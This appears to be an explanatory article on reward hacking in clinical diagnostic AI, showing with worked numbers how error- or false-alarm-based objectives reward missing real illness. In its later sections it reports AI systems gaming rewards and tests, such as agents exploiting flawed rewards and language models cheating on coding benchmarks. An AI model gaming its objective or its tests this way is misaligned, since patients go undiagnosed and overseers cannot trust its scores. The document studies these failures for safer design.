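# Reward hacking in clinical AI: how a system can cut its error count by missing real illness

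## How a diagnostic system can make fewer errors by finding less disease

Reward hacking means scoring well on a stated objective without achieving what its designers wanted. A diagnostic AI system reads scans, blood results or monitor signals and classifies each patient as ill or healthy. If its developers train it to make as few errors as possible, or a hospital judges it by how rarely it raises a false alarm, it can improve its score by classifying fewer patients as ill. It then misses some patients whose illness it would otherwise have detected.

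In a made-up example, 10,000 people take a test for a disease that 100 of them have. Tool A misses 10 of the sick people and wrongly flags 495 healthy ones, for a total of 505 errors. Tool B misses 50 sick people and wrongly flags about 40 healthy ones, for a total of about 90. If every error counts equally, Tool B is more than five times as good, even though it gives 40 more sick people a clean result.

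A rule that calls everyone healthy, using no medical information, makes 100 errors, one for each sick person. It raises no false alarms, so no tool can beat it on that measure. It makes slightly more total errors than Tool B and far fewer than Tool A, even though Tool A is the only one of the three that finds most of the disease.

### The four cells behind the scores

Each person is either ill or healthy, and the tool labels each person ill or healthy, so there are four possible results.

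| | Person is ill (100) | Person is healthy (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls the person ill | Found: A 90, B 50, empty rule 0 | False alarm: A 495, B 40, empty rule 0 |
| Tool calls the person healthy | Missed case: A 10, B 50, empty rule 100 | Correctly cleared: A 9,405, B 9,860, empty rule 9,900 |

A false alarm, or false positive, occurs when a system calls a healthy person ill, or when a bedside monitor sounds an alert but no event has occurred. A missed case, or false negative, occurs when the system calls a sick person healthy, or when the monitor gives no alert for a real event. Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease, here 1%.

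The usual measures are all ratios calculated from these cells. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the system calls ill, and it uses the left-hand column alone. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the system calls healthy, and it uses the right-hand column. Positive predictive value (also called precision) is the share of people called ill who really are, and it uses the top row.

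| | Tool A | Tool B | Everyone healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 56% | undefined |
| Total errors | 505 | 90 | 100 |
| Accuracy (share of calls that are right) | 94.95% | 99.1% | 99% |

The reason Tool B does so well is that the two columns differ so much in size. With N people and prevalence p, the number of errors is

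N × [p × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

In the example, one percentage point of sensitivity changes the error count by 1, and one percentage point of specificity changes it by 99. Tool B gives up 40 points of sensitivity and gains 4.6 points of specificity, so it makes 415 fewer errors overall. Screening often targets diseases this rare. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) cites figures for American mammography in which radiologists call back 12% of the women they screen, and only 0.53% of screens lead to a cancer diagnosis.

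Most diagnostic models estimate a risk, and somebody then picks a decision threshold, the risk above which the system calls a person ill. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but adds missed cases. Given their figures, Tools A and B could be the same model at two thresholds, in which case an engineer could turn A into B by changing one number. A system's objective is whatever quantity people try to improve when they train, tune, select or pay for it. It can be a loss function in the training code, a reward, or a performance target in a hospital's contract.

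Real tests can differ in the same way as the two tools. Chang, Hao and Mao (2026), in *FIT and molecular tests versus colonoscopy*, modelled one round of bowel-cancer screening for 9.2 million Americans, using accuracy figures from published trials. FIT, a cheap test for hidden blood in the stool, gave 329,047 false alarms and missed 15,668 cancers. Cologuard, which looks for DNA markers as well as blood, gave 932,300 false alarms and missed 4,605 cancers. FIT therefore made little more than a third as many errors as Cologuard but missed over three times as many cancers. Calling all 9.2 million people healthy would have produced 59,800 errors, far fewer than either test.

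This does not make FIT the worse choice. It cost $57, compared with $651 for Cologuard, and guidelines call for it every year rather than every three years, so a cancer missed in one round may be found in the next. Chang and colleagues, who work for a test maker, present screening with FIT first as a cheaper way to get a broadly comparable yield. That argument depends on price and repeat testing, which the error count leaves out.

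### What counts as reward hacking

The term "reward hacking" comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually does more of whatever brings the reward in. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes instead of cleaning. Similarly, a diagnostic rule that calls everyone healthy can get a good score without finding any disease.

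Amodei and colleagues also traced some cases of reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being good when people make it a target. A low number of false alarms is a fair sign of a good diagnostic tool as long as everyone is trying to find disease. Once the goal is to lower that number, it can drop without any improvement in diagnosis.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" places reward hacking among the faults of the objective, which do harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Such a fault, in what people asked the system to achieve, is a specification error, while a fault in how well the system predicts is a modelling error. Tool B may have no modelling error, and the next section gives a proof that better prediction would not fix it.

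A formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a proxy, the reward that the system actually optimises, with the true reward. Write J₁ for the value of a policy under the proxy and J₂ for its value under the true reward, a policy being any rule for choosing what to do. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

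J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from the first policy to the second improves the score but makes the real outcome worse. Moving from Tool A to Tool B is an example. If the proxy is the negative of the error count, A scores −505 and B scores −90. To calculate the true reward, somebody has to judge how bad a missed case is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it is as bad as 20 false alarms. Then Tool A does 495 + 200 = 695 units of harm, Tool B does 40 + 1,000 = 1,040, and the empty rule, which finds nobody, does 2,000. Ranking the three by false alarms reverses this order.

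That conclusion depends on the supposition. Tool A finds 40 more sick people than Tool B but raises 455 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra patient found. Someone who would accept fewer than 11 extra false alarms to find one more sick person ought to choose Tool B, and for that person B's lower error count reflects a better tool rather than a hack. An accusation of reward hacking in diagnosis therefore always assumes a view about how bad it is to miss an illness compared with raising a false alarm, and it is better to state that view openly.

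Skalse and colleagues also proved that if every possible policy is available, including randomised ones, a proxy can be safe in their sense only if it ranks policies just as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing. For a finite list of policies, some non-trivial safe pairs of proxy and true reward always exist. This helps somewhat when a hospital is choosing among three finished products, because it can check the ranking directly. That check isn't possible when a training process searches through millions of possible models.

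People use "reward hacking" in a narrow sense and a wide one. In the narrow sense, which Skalse and colleagues keep to, a reinforcement learner finds a way to exploit its reward. The wide sense doesn't require a machine that learns. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for any behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the intended outcome. Their examples include King Midas and a student who copies a classmate's homework. In this sense, the optimiser can be an engineer who raises a threshold until the error count stops falling, or a hospital that buys Tool B because its management has set a target for false alarms. Nobody in either case has to be careless or dishonest, since they may simply never have looked at the left-hand column.

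*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between two problems that need different remedies. When the reward itself is flawed, the remedy is to change what earns reward. When the reward is reasonable but a gap in the surroundings, such as a software bug, lets an agent bypass the task, the remedy is to close the gap. The two problems overlap. Tool B's reward is flawed, so tightening its test conditions would not help much.

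Most of the questions ahead concern reward hacking in the wide sense, because they arise whoever or whatever does the optimising. They are whether a better model helps, how to test a score, how to count missed illness and how heavily to weigh it, how to pair a minimum sensitivity with a minimum specificity, and what to check in trials and daily use. The narrow sense applies to language models that diagnose or write reports, because these models do learn from a reward. Judging the evidence as a whole requires both senses.

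### An early clinical account

In *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) sorted safety problems in medical AI by how soon they expected each to matter, and listed "insensitivity to impact" among the short-term ones. Their example has the same problem as Tool B. A system trained for maximum accuracy achieves it by classifying benign skin lesions correctly at the expense of occasionally missing a malignant one.

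They contrast this with dermatologists, who also find it hard to tell benign from malignant moles but tend to call doubtful ones malignant. This lowers the dermatologists' measured accuracy, but Challen and colleagues consider it critical for safety. Comparing doctors and machines on accuracy alone therefore penalises doctors for appropriate caution. Challen and colleagues proposed training such systems on the consequences of missed diagnoses and over-diagnosis, as well as on the right answers.

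"Reward hacking" appears separately in the same table, among the long-term problems, with a quite different example. An automatic pump gives heparin, a drug that slows clotting, and is rewarded when a blood test shows the clotting time in the right range. The pump might learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test. The readings would look good, but the patient's clotting would be poorly controlled the rest of the time. Challen and colleagues described the long-term problems as "merely theoretical in medicine" at the time, but researchers have since observed reward hacking in trained medical models. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was rewarded on a single measure of overlap with radiologists' reports. The model produced very short reports that scored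 worse on most other measures.

Keeping the two entries apart makes sense on the narrow definition, because a skin-lesion classifier learns once from labelled pictures, while the pump keeps learning as it acts. But the separation can mislead someone who has to write an objective, because both systems have the same fault of optimizing a measured quantity in place of a clinical one. The classifier can acquire this fault through ordinary training on an accuracy score, without any autonomy or ingenuity.

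### Why hospitals want fewer false alarms

False alarms do a lot of harm, including missed illness, so rewarding a system for raising fewer of them can be justified.

Intensive care devices produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, more than 80% of which require no intervention, according to research cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026). Such alarms are not necessarily false, because a monitor can correctly detect a change that needs no treatment. But *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* (Au-Yeung, Sahani and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier study in which experts reviewed heart-rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false, meaning that the rhythm problem they signaled was not present. Noise in these units often exceeds 80 decibels.

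Staff who hear these alarms all day stop reacting to them. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* describes this alarm fatigue as a desensitisation that makes the response to an alarm late, inadequate or absent. It could reverse the ranking of the two tools, because sensitivity counts a sick person as detected whether or not anyone responds to the alarm. If doctors came to ignore half of Tool A's 585 alarms at random, they would reach 45 sick people, fewer than the 50 they would reach by acting on every alarm from Tool B.

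In screening, false positives burden healthy people. Ho and colleagues followed 903,495 American women through nearly three million mammograms. They estimated that over ten years of annual screening, about half of women have at least one false-positive recall (49.6% with three-dimensional mammography, 56.3% with standard digital mammography), and about one in nine has a false-positive biopsy recommendation. The harms they list include anxiety, pain, extra radiation, lost working time and out-of-pocket costs, as well as the risk of infection and scarring from biopsy.

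*Age-Based Screening for Lung Cancer Surveillance in the US*, a modelling study, estimates that age-based lung screening at 14.4% participation would produce 3.3 million false positives a year, which could lead to 260,000 invasive procedures and about 1,000 complications.

The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the yearly cost of false-positive mammograms in the United States at $2.8 billion. It adds that the follow-up work takes up scanners and radiologists' time, which may delay care for patients who already have symptoms.

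So an objective has to penalize false alarms, and the difficulty is deciding how heavily to penalize missed cases in comparison. The score that Au-Yeung and colleagues used, from a 2015 public competition on intensive-care alarms, is a serious attempt to set that balance. It divides the correct calls by the sum of correct calls, false alarms and five times the missed events, and multiplies by 100. Tool B would score 97.2 on that formula, the rule that calls everyone healthy 95.2, and Tool A 94.6. Tool A comes last even with the fivefold penalty, because a missed case would have to count about 11 times as much as a false alarm before A began to overtake B.

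An algorithm can reduce false alarms without missing more real events. Au-Yeung and colleagues describe two earlier algorithms for filtering heart-rhythm alarms. One suppressed 59.7% of false alarms and no true ones, except in ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, where it suppressed 9.4% of true alarms. The other suppressed no true alarms and between 19.7% and 100% of false ones, depending on the type of rhythm. A hospital that tracked only the drop in false alarms could easily prefer the first.

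## Why a better model does not cure a wrong objective

Some alarm filters remove false alarms without losing real events. But even with a good model, the choice of objective still matters, and a short calculation shows why when the objective is a plain count of errors.

### The rule that makes the fewest errors

If a patient has the disease with probability p, calling the patient ill adds 1 − p expected errors to the count, and calling the patient healthy adds p. Calling the patient ill therefore adds fewer expected errors only when p is above 0.5. Since the total is the sum over patients, a system minimizes its expected errors by calling each patient ill if they are more likely ill than not, and healthy otherwise.

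The same calculation applies to a good model. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match the observed frequencies, and it gives 100 patients a 40% risk of cancer. Forty of them have cancer. Calling all 100 ill would produce 60 errors and calling them all healthy would produce 40, so a system that minimises errors sends all 100 home.

If the objective counts only false alarms, calling a patient ill adds an expected 1 − p to the count, where p is the probability that the patient is ill, and calling the patient healthy adds nothing. The best policy under this objective is therefore to call nobody ill, however good the model is.

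The same holds if Tools A and B are the same calibrated model used at two thresholds. Suppose that model sorts the 10,000 people into three groups.

| Group | People | Of whom ill | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 50 | 56% |
| Middle | 495 | 40 | 8% |
| Low | 9,415 | 10 | 0.1% |

Calling only the high-risk group ill gives Tool B, and calling the middle group ill as well gives Tool A. Minimising errors produces Tool B because only the high-risk group has a risk of illness above 50%. The 40 sick people whom B misses and A finds are all in the middle group, whose risk the model estimated correctly.

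Developers can end up with this rule without choosing it. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) notes that standard learning algorithms are designed to maximize accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. The popular programming library scikit-learn also uses 0.5 by default, but its documentation page *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is "most likely not optimal".

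### When a missed case costs more than a false alarm

The calculation extends easily to unequal costs. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a missed case, and let correct calls cost nothing. Calling a patient ill now has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and calling the patient healthy has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The two are equal at the threshold

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN),

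and the cheapest policy is to call ill everyone whose risk is above it. Elkan gave a more general version that also allows correct calls to have costs, and pointed out that the decision depends on only one number. Here that number is the exchange rate, the number of extra false alarms that someone would accept to find one more sick person. If the exchange rate is r, the threshold is 1/(1 + r).

| Exchange rate | Threshold | Choice between A and B |
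|---|---|---|
| 0 (only false alarms count) | 100% | Neither: call nobody ill |
| 1 (every error counts the same) | 50% | B |
| 5 | 17% | B |
| 20 | 4.8% | A |

The switch from B to A comes at an exchange rate of about 11, where the threshold drops past the middle group's 8%.

Doctors have long used probability thresholds far below one half. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the formal reasoning in medicine to papers by Pauker and Kassirer from 1975 and 1980. They also cite an American guideline that recommends considering a preventive drug once a woman's predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66%. Under the formula, that cut-off implies that one untreated future cancer is about as bad as 59 unnecessary courses of the drug. A later section discusses how to choose such a figure for a diagnostic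 system.

The 50% cut-off has also performed poorly on real hospital data. Xu, Maity and Dubin (2025), in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning*, predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital, using records from more than 50,000 American patients in 17 diagnostic groups. Their best models were good at ranking patients by risk. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a model gave the higher risk to the one who died 85% of the time for sepsis and 92% for cardiac arrest, compared with 50% for guessing (this measure is called the AUROC). Even after recalibrating the predicted risks, Xu and colleagues concluded that 0.5 was a less appropriate threshold than the one that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. For a calibrated model, that threshold equals the death rate in the group, which was 16% for sepsis.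 The same arithmetic applies to diagnosis, although their task was to predict death.

### Telling a wrong objective from a weak model

When a hospital finds sick patients among those its system has cleared, it can test whether the objective or the model is at fault by changing one at a time. It first keeps the model and changes the objective, then restores the original objective and improves the model. The hospital has a specification error if the first change recovers the missed cases, and a modelling error if the second does.

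Suppose engineers improve the three-group model so that it splits the middle group in two. One new group has 70 people with a 40% risk, of whom 28 are ill, and the other has 425 people with a 3% risk, of whom 12 are ill.

| | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Every error counts the same (threshold 50%) | 50 missed, 40 false alarms | 50 missed, 40 false alarms |
| A missed case counts as 20 false alarms (threshold 4.8%) | 10 missed, 495 false alarms | 22 missed, 82 false alarms |

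Changing the objective recovers 40 of the 50 missed cases. Improving the model under the old objective recovers none, because a 40% risk estimate is still below the 50% threshold for flagging a patient. Tool B's fault is therefore a specification error. The improved model helps only under the new objective, where it misses 12 more sick people than the original but raises 413 fewer false alarms, lowering the total harm from 695 units to 522.

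True modelling errors give the opposite result. A skin-lesion classifier might, for example, learn to detect the ruler that doctors often place beside a suspicious mole, and ignore the mole. In photographs without a ruler, it would give malignant moles the same tiny risk as harmless ones. No reasonable change to the penalties for each kind of error would help, since a threshold low enough to catch these cancers would flag almost everyone. The developers would need to retrain the classifier on pictures in which rulers are no more common beside cancers than beside harmless moles.

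A change of population can also produce modelling errors, even when the objective is sound. For example, a model may be well calibrated in a screening programme where 1% of people are ill and then be used in a clinic where 10% are. If the disease looks the same in both places, a clinic patient with a true risk of 20% gets an estimate of about 2.2%, and the system misses that patient even at the 4.8% threshold. Elkan proved a formula for correcting the estimates when only the prevalence has changed. In this case it multiplies the odds of disease by 11, which brings the estimate back to 20%.

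A system can have both a faulty model and a wrong objective, which makes its results harder to interpret. Dominitz and Manski studied maximum regret, the worst-case loss compared with the best possible decisions. With a correct model and the right thresholds, maximum regret falls to zero as the data grow without limit. In their simulations, a wrong threshold could keep it far above zero even with unlimited data. They also warn that a threshold that is right for a correct model may be wrong for a faulty one. If changing the model and changing the objective each bring only a partial recovery, a hospital should therefore try both together.

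### Predicting the wrong thing accurately

In the examples so far, the system estimated the right quantity but applied the wrong threshold. An objective can also be based on the wrong quantity. The best-documented medical case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined this algorithm. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

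The care programme offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex needs. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were considered by their own doctor. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. Health systems treated that prediction as a measure of medical need.

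Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital. The scores predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Because they received less care, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A perfect cost forecast would have reproduced this difference. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the health gap closed, the Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

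Obermeyer and colleagues then carried out the first half of the test described above. They trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. Each row below describes the patients whom one model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
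|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Of the three models, the cost model predicted costs best but missed the most illness. Anyone who judged them by how well they predicted costs would have chosen it.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, and kept the data and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Since only the target had changed, the fault lay in the target. These figures describe who would be chosen for the programme, not whether anyone's health improved.

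A developer may be able to compare targets before building a full system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents a method for spotting a biased target and tests it on a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

### What more capable systems do with a flawed reward

The formal definition of reward hacking helps explain why improving a model cannot by itself make its objective safe. If a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms, Tools A and B are enough to make the error count hackable, as Skalse and colleagues define it. A better model adds new policies but removes none, because an engineer can always ignore its extra information, so the error count stays hackable.

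Skalse and colleagues give an example of a reward that, like an error count, weights things wrongly. A robot earns one point for each room it cleans, but the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner. The robot earns more points for cleaning the two less valuable rooms than for cleaning only the most valuable one, which the owner would prefer. If the third room were worth 2, equal points would be safe. Scoring unequal things equally therefore does no harm until one of them outweighs several others combined, as a missed cancer may outweigh several false alarms.

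The definition covers only whether a hack is possible. To see how often hacks happen, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained reinforcement learning agents on nine flawed rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, an Atari game and insulin dosing. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks and, in some tests, the training time or the precision of actions and observations. They scored every agent on both the flawed reward and the true one.

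More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. This happened with five of the nine rewards, and in four of those the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain model size. In one traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of all cars, while the real aim was short journeys. Small models merged their cars onto a motorway, which delayed the traffic slightly. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the motorway moving fast.

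The type of flaw seems to have mattered. Four of the nine rewards included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly, as an error count does, and Pan and colleagues list only one of these as causing misalignment. Another four replaced or omitted a consideration, and they list three of these as causing misalignment. A count of false alarms alone has this second kind of flaw because it omits missed illness. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule. The medical case is also debatable, because larger models lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and this counted as failure only because Pan and colleagues took the patient's true goal to be low cost.

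Later tests with language models have had mixed results on whether capability makes reward hacking worse. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and OpenAI's GPT-5, the best performer among them, cheated on 54% of one set of tasks. Newer Claude models, however, cheated less than an older one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend on 30 large programming tasks. It measured how much better each agent did on visible tests than on hidden tests of the same requirements. The gap was smaller for stronger models but never reached zero, and giving agents more attempts did not reliably close it.

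The two benchmarks measure different things, which may explain the disagreement. A weak programmer who makes honest mistakes will also do worse on hidden tests, so part of the gap in *SpecBench* may reflect a lack of skill, and skill improves with capability. Training matters as well as size. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that, of two closely related DeepSeek models compared in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the base version exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and the version with extra reinforcement learning 13.9%. The survey draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from comparisons between models.

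In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) came closest to the test for telling the two faults apart. They trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid games. In some games, the reward matched the designer's aim and the difficulty lay elsewhere. One of these changed its layout between training and testing, and training largely solved it. In other games, the reward was wrong. One rewarded the agent for crossing arrows on a race track, and the models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest models scored about 22 points this way, but near zero out of a maximum of about 50 on the real aim of completing laps.

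In a game with a correct reward, most models still learned to walk into water because they mistook it for the goal, so a correct objective does not guarantee a good system. All of this evidence comes from games, simulations and programming, so it shows how optimisation can go wrong but not how often diagnostic tools fail.

### Is it only a badly chosen threshold?

An engineer could object that Tool B isn't reward hacking, because someone simply left the threshold at 50% and changing it would fix the problem.

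This is largely right for Tool B. If the model produces calibrated risks and the developers have kept them, a hospital can turn B into A in minutes by changing the threshold, without retraining. But somebody has to choose the new threshold by some standard. An engineer who tunes it to minimise errors will arrive at 50% again, even after careful testing, because minimising errors is the objective that produced the wrong threshold in the first place.

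Some systems also have no threshold to correct. Elkan describes a standard method for building decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions. When one class is rare, the method often removes every question from the tree and puts everyone in the common class. No threshold can then separate the sick from the healthy, because every patient gets the same answer. A language model that writes "no abnormality" in a report may also not provide a risk estimate to which a threshold could be applied.

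Changing the threshold also can't fix a wrong ranking. If the health systems in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues had lowered their cut-off from the 97th percentile to the 90th, they would have admitted more patients, but still in order of expected cost. Sicker patients with low expected costs would still have ranked below healthier patients with high ones.

Tool B's threshold counts as "reward hacking" in the wide sense of the term but not in the narrow one, and which sense we use matters little. But calling the threshold a mere technical setting is risky, because it suggests that an engineer can correct it without asking anyone how bad a missed case is.

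### Does better separation close the gap?

Another objection is that the conflict exists only because models are uncertain. A perfect model would give every sick person a risk of 100% and every healthy person a risk of 0%. Any threshold in between would produce the same classifications, and a system that minimised errors would find every case of disease.

The 50% rule and the harm-based rule classify people differently only when their risk lies between the two thresholds. If one missed illness is as harmful as r false alarms, calling a person in that range healthy instead of ill adds r × p − (1 − p) units of expected harm, where p is the person's risk and one unit is the harm of a false alarm. When nobody is left in that range, the extra harm is zero.

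Improving a model can increase the extra harm caused by the wrong objective. With the original three-group model, minimising errors caused 1,040 units of harm and the cost-based rule caused 695, a difference of 345. With the improved model, the difference is 518, because that model identified 70 people at a 40% risk and the 50% rule still called them all healthy.

A standard textbook model shows how well a test must separate sick people from healthy ones. Suppose the test gives each person a score, and the scores of the sick and the healthy follow bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for the sick. As before, 1% of 10,000 people are ill, and a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms.

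| AUROC | Sick people found, 50% threshold | Sick people found, 4.8% threshold | Extra harm from the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0% | 14% | 95 |
| 0.92 | 10% | 58% | 610 |
| 0.98 | 49% | 83% | 495 |
| 0.998 | 80% | 95% | 210 |
| 0.9998 | 94% | 99% | 65 |

As the model improves, the extra harm first rises, because neither rule can achieve much with a nearly useless model, and then falls towards zero. At an AUROC of 0.92, which many developers would consider good, the system with the fewest errors finds only one sick person in ten. The choice of objective stops mattering much only when the model separates sick people from healthy ones almost perfectly. The figures depend on the bell curves and the low prevalence, and the gap would be smaller for a common disease. But some early tumours leave no trace on a scan, so no model can use the scan to put those patients' risks close to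 100%.

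## Testing a proposed score against strategies that ignore the patient

Anyone can catch many bad objectives before training starts, using only arithmetic. The check compares a useful tool with four strategies that take no diagnostic skill:

- call everyone healthy
- call everyone ill
- call people ill at random
- refuse to answer the hard cases, and call everyone else healthy

If a strategy that ignores the patient scores higher than a useful tool, the score is unsafe, because whoever optimises it can raise it by giving up on diagnosis.

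To run the check, the hospital writes the score as a formula in the four cells (sick people found, sick people missed, false alarms, healthy people cleared). It then fills in the numbers of sick and healthy people expected where the system will be used, which may differ a lot from the numbers in the training data. It also has to choose an example of a useful tool, which need not exist yet. Here the example is Tool A, if we assume, as before, that a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms.

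If an empty strategy outscores Tool A but does more harm, the score is hackable under the definition by Skalse and colleagues. Failing to find such a strategy proves much less, so it helps to add a fifth test comparing the useful tool (Tool A) with the same model at a higher threshold (Tool B).

### Six common scores

F1 is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity, so it stays low if either one is low. Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of sensitivity and specificity. AUROC (area under the ROC curve) is the ranking measure introduced earlier, and its figures for Tools A and B apply if both use the three-group model from the previous section. The refusing strategy declines to answer for the 585 people in that model's high and middle groups and calls the other 9,415 healthy. Its scores cover only those 9,415 people.

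| Strategy | Accuracy | False alarms | Positive predictive value | F1 | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 94.95% | 495 | 15% | 0.26 | 92.5% | 0.94 |
| Tool B | 99.1% | 40 | 56% | 0.53 | 74.8% | 0.94 |
| Everyone healthy | 99% | 0 | undefined | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Everyone ill | 1% | 9,900 | 1% | 0.02 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1% of people ill, at random | 98% | 99 | 1% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.5 |
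| Refuse the hard cases | 99.9% | 0 | undefined | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |

Accuracy and the false-alarm count fail the test. On both, Tool A scores worse than three of the four strategies that ignore the patient, including the one that picks 100 people at random and finds one sick person on average.

Positive predictive value and F1 pass the test, since every strategy that ignores the patient scores close to zero on them when the score is defined. But Tool B still scores well above Tool A on both. They are also the scores, along with accuracy and the false-alarm count, that improve here when the system diagnoses fewer people. Positive predictive value is easier to exploit than F1. A tool that flags one patient with an unmistakable tumour and clears everybody else has a positive predictive value of 100%, yet it misses 99 of the 100 sick people. Its F1 is only 0.02, because F1 includes sensitivity.

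F1 has a subtler problem because it sets a trade-off nobody chose between false alarms and missed cases. It equals twice the number of sick people flagged, divided by the total number flagged plus the total number sick. Flagging an extra group therefore raises F1 only if the group's risk is more than half the current F1. For Tool B that cut-off is 26%, so the middle group, whose risk is 8%, stays unflagged. A 26% cut-off is equivalent to counting one missed case as just under three false alarms.

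Balanced accuracy also sets how many false alarms equal one missed case. It gives a percentage point of sensitivity (one sick person here) the same weight as a percentage point of specificity (99 healthy people), so one missed case counts the same as 99 false alarms. At 10% prevalence the ratio would be 9, and at 50% it would be 1, even if the disease and its treatment were the same. Balanced accuracy favours Tool A here because the disease is rare, which is not a medical reason to prefer it.

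Both tools have the same AUROC because it depends only on how the model ranks people, and moving the threshold doesn't change the ranking. So diagnosing fewer people can't raise the AUROC, but a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would not notice if an engineer turned Tool A into Tool B.

### What current guidance recommends

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 performance measures against two requirements. The final version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*.

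The two requirements are that a measure be "proper", meaning that no wrong set of risks can be expected to score better than the correct risks, and that it either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the consequences of different errors, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures met both requirements, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither. Accuracy, balanced accuracy, sensitivity and positive predictive value are all improper at most thresholds doctors would want to use. Accuracy is proper only at a threshold of 50%, and balanced accuracy only at a threshold equal to the prevalence.

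Van Calster and colleagues used ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant, to illustrate the problem. Their data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Guidelines often recommend a risk threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each woman who needs one. ADNEX underestimated the risks in this group, so the researchers recalibrated it, which raised the estimates without changing how the women ranked by risk. The counts below for the recalibrated model are calculated from its published sensitivity and specificity.

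| At a 10% threshold | Original ADNEX | Recalibrated ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 20 | 7 |
| False alarms | 164 | 269 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Recalibration found 13 more cancers but raised 105 more false alarms, or about eight for each extra cancer. The surgeons' threshold allows nine, so by their standard the recalibrated model is slightly better. Yet it scores clearly worse on accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1. Even balanced accuracy is higher for the model that misses more cancers, because nearly half of these women had cancer, and at that rate the score gives a missed cancer about the same weight as a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated and tested the model on the same women, which makes the new version look a little better than it is, but this doesn't explain why the three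 scores fell as the predicted risks became more accurate.

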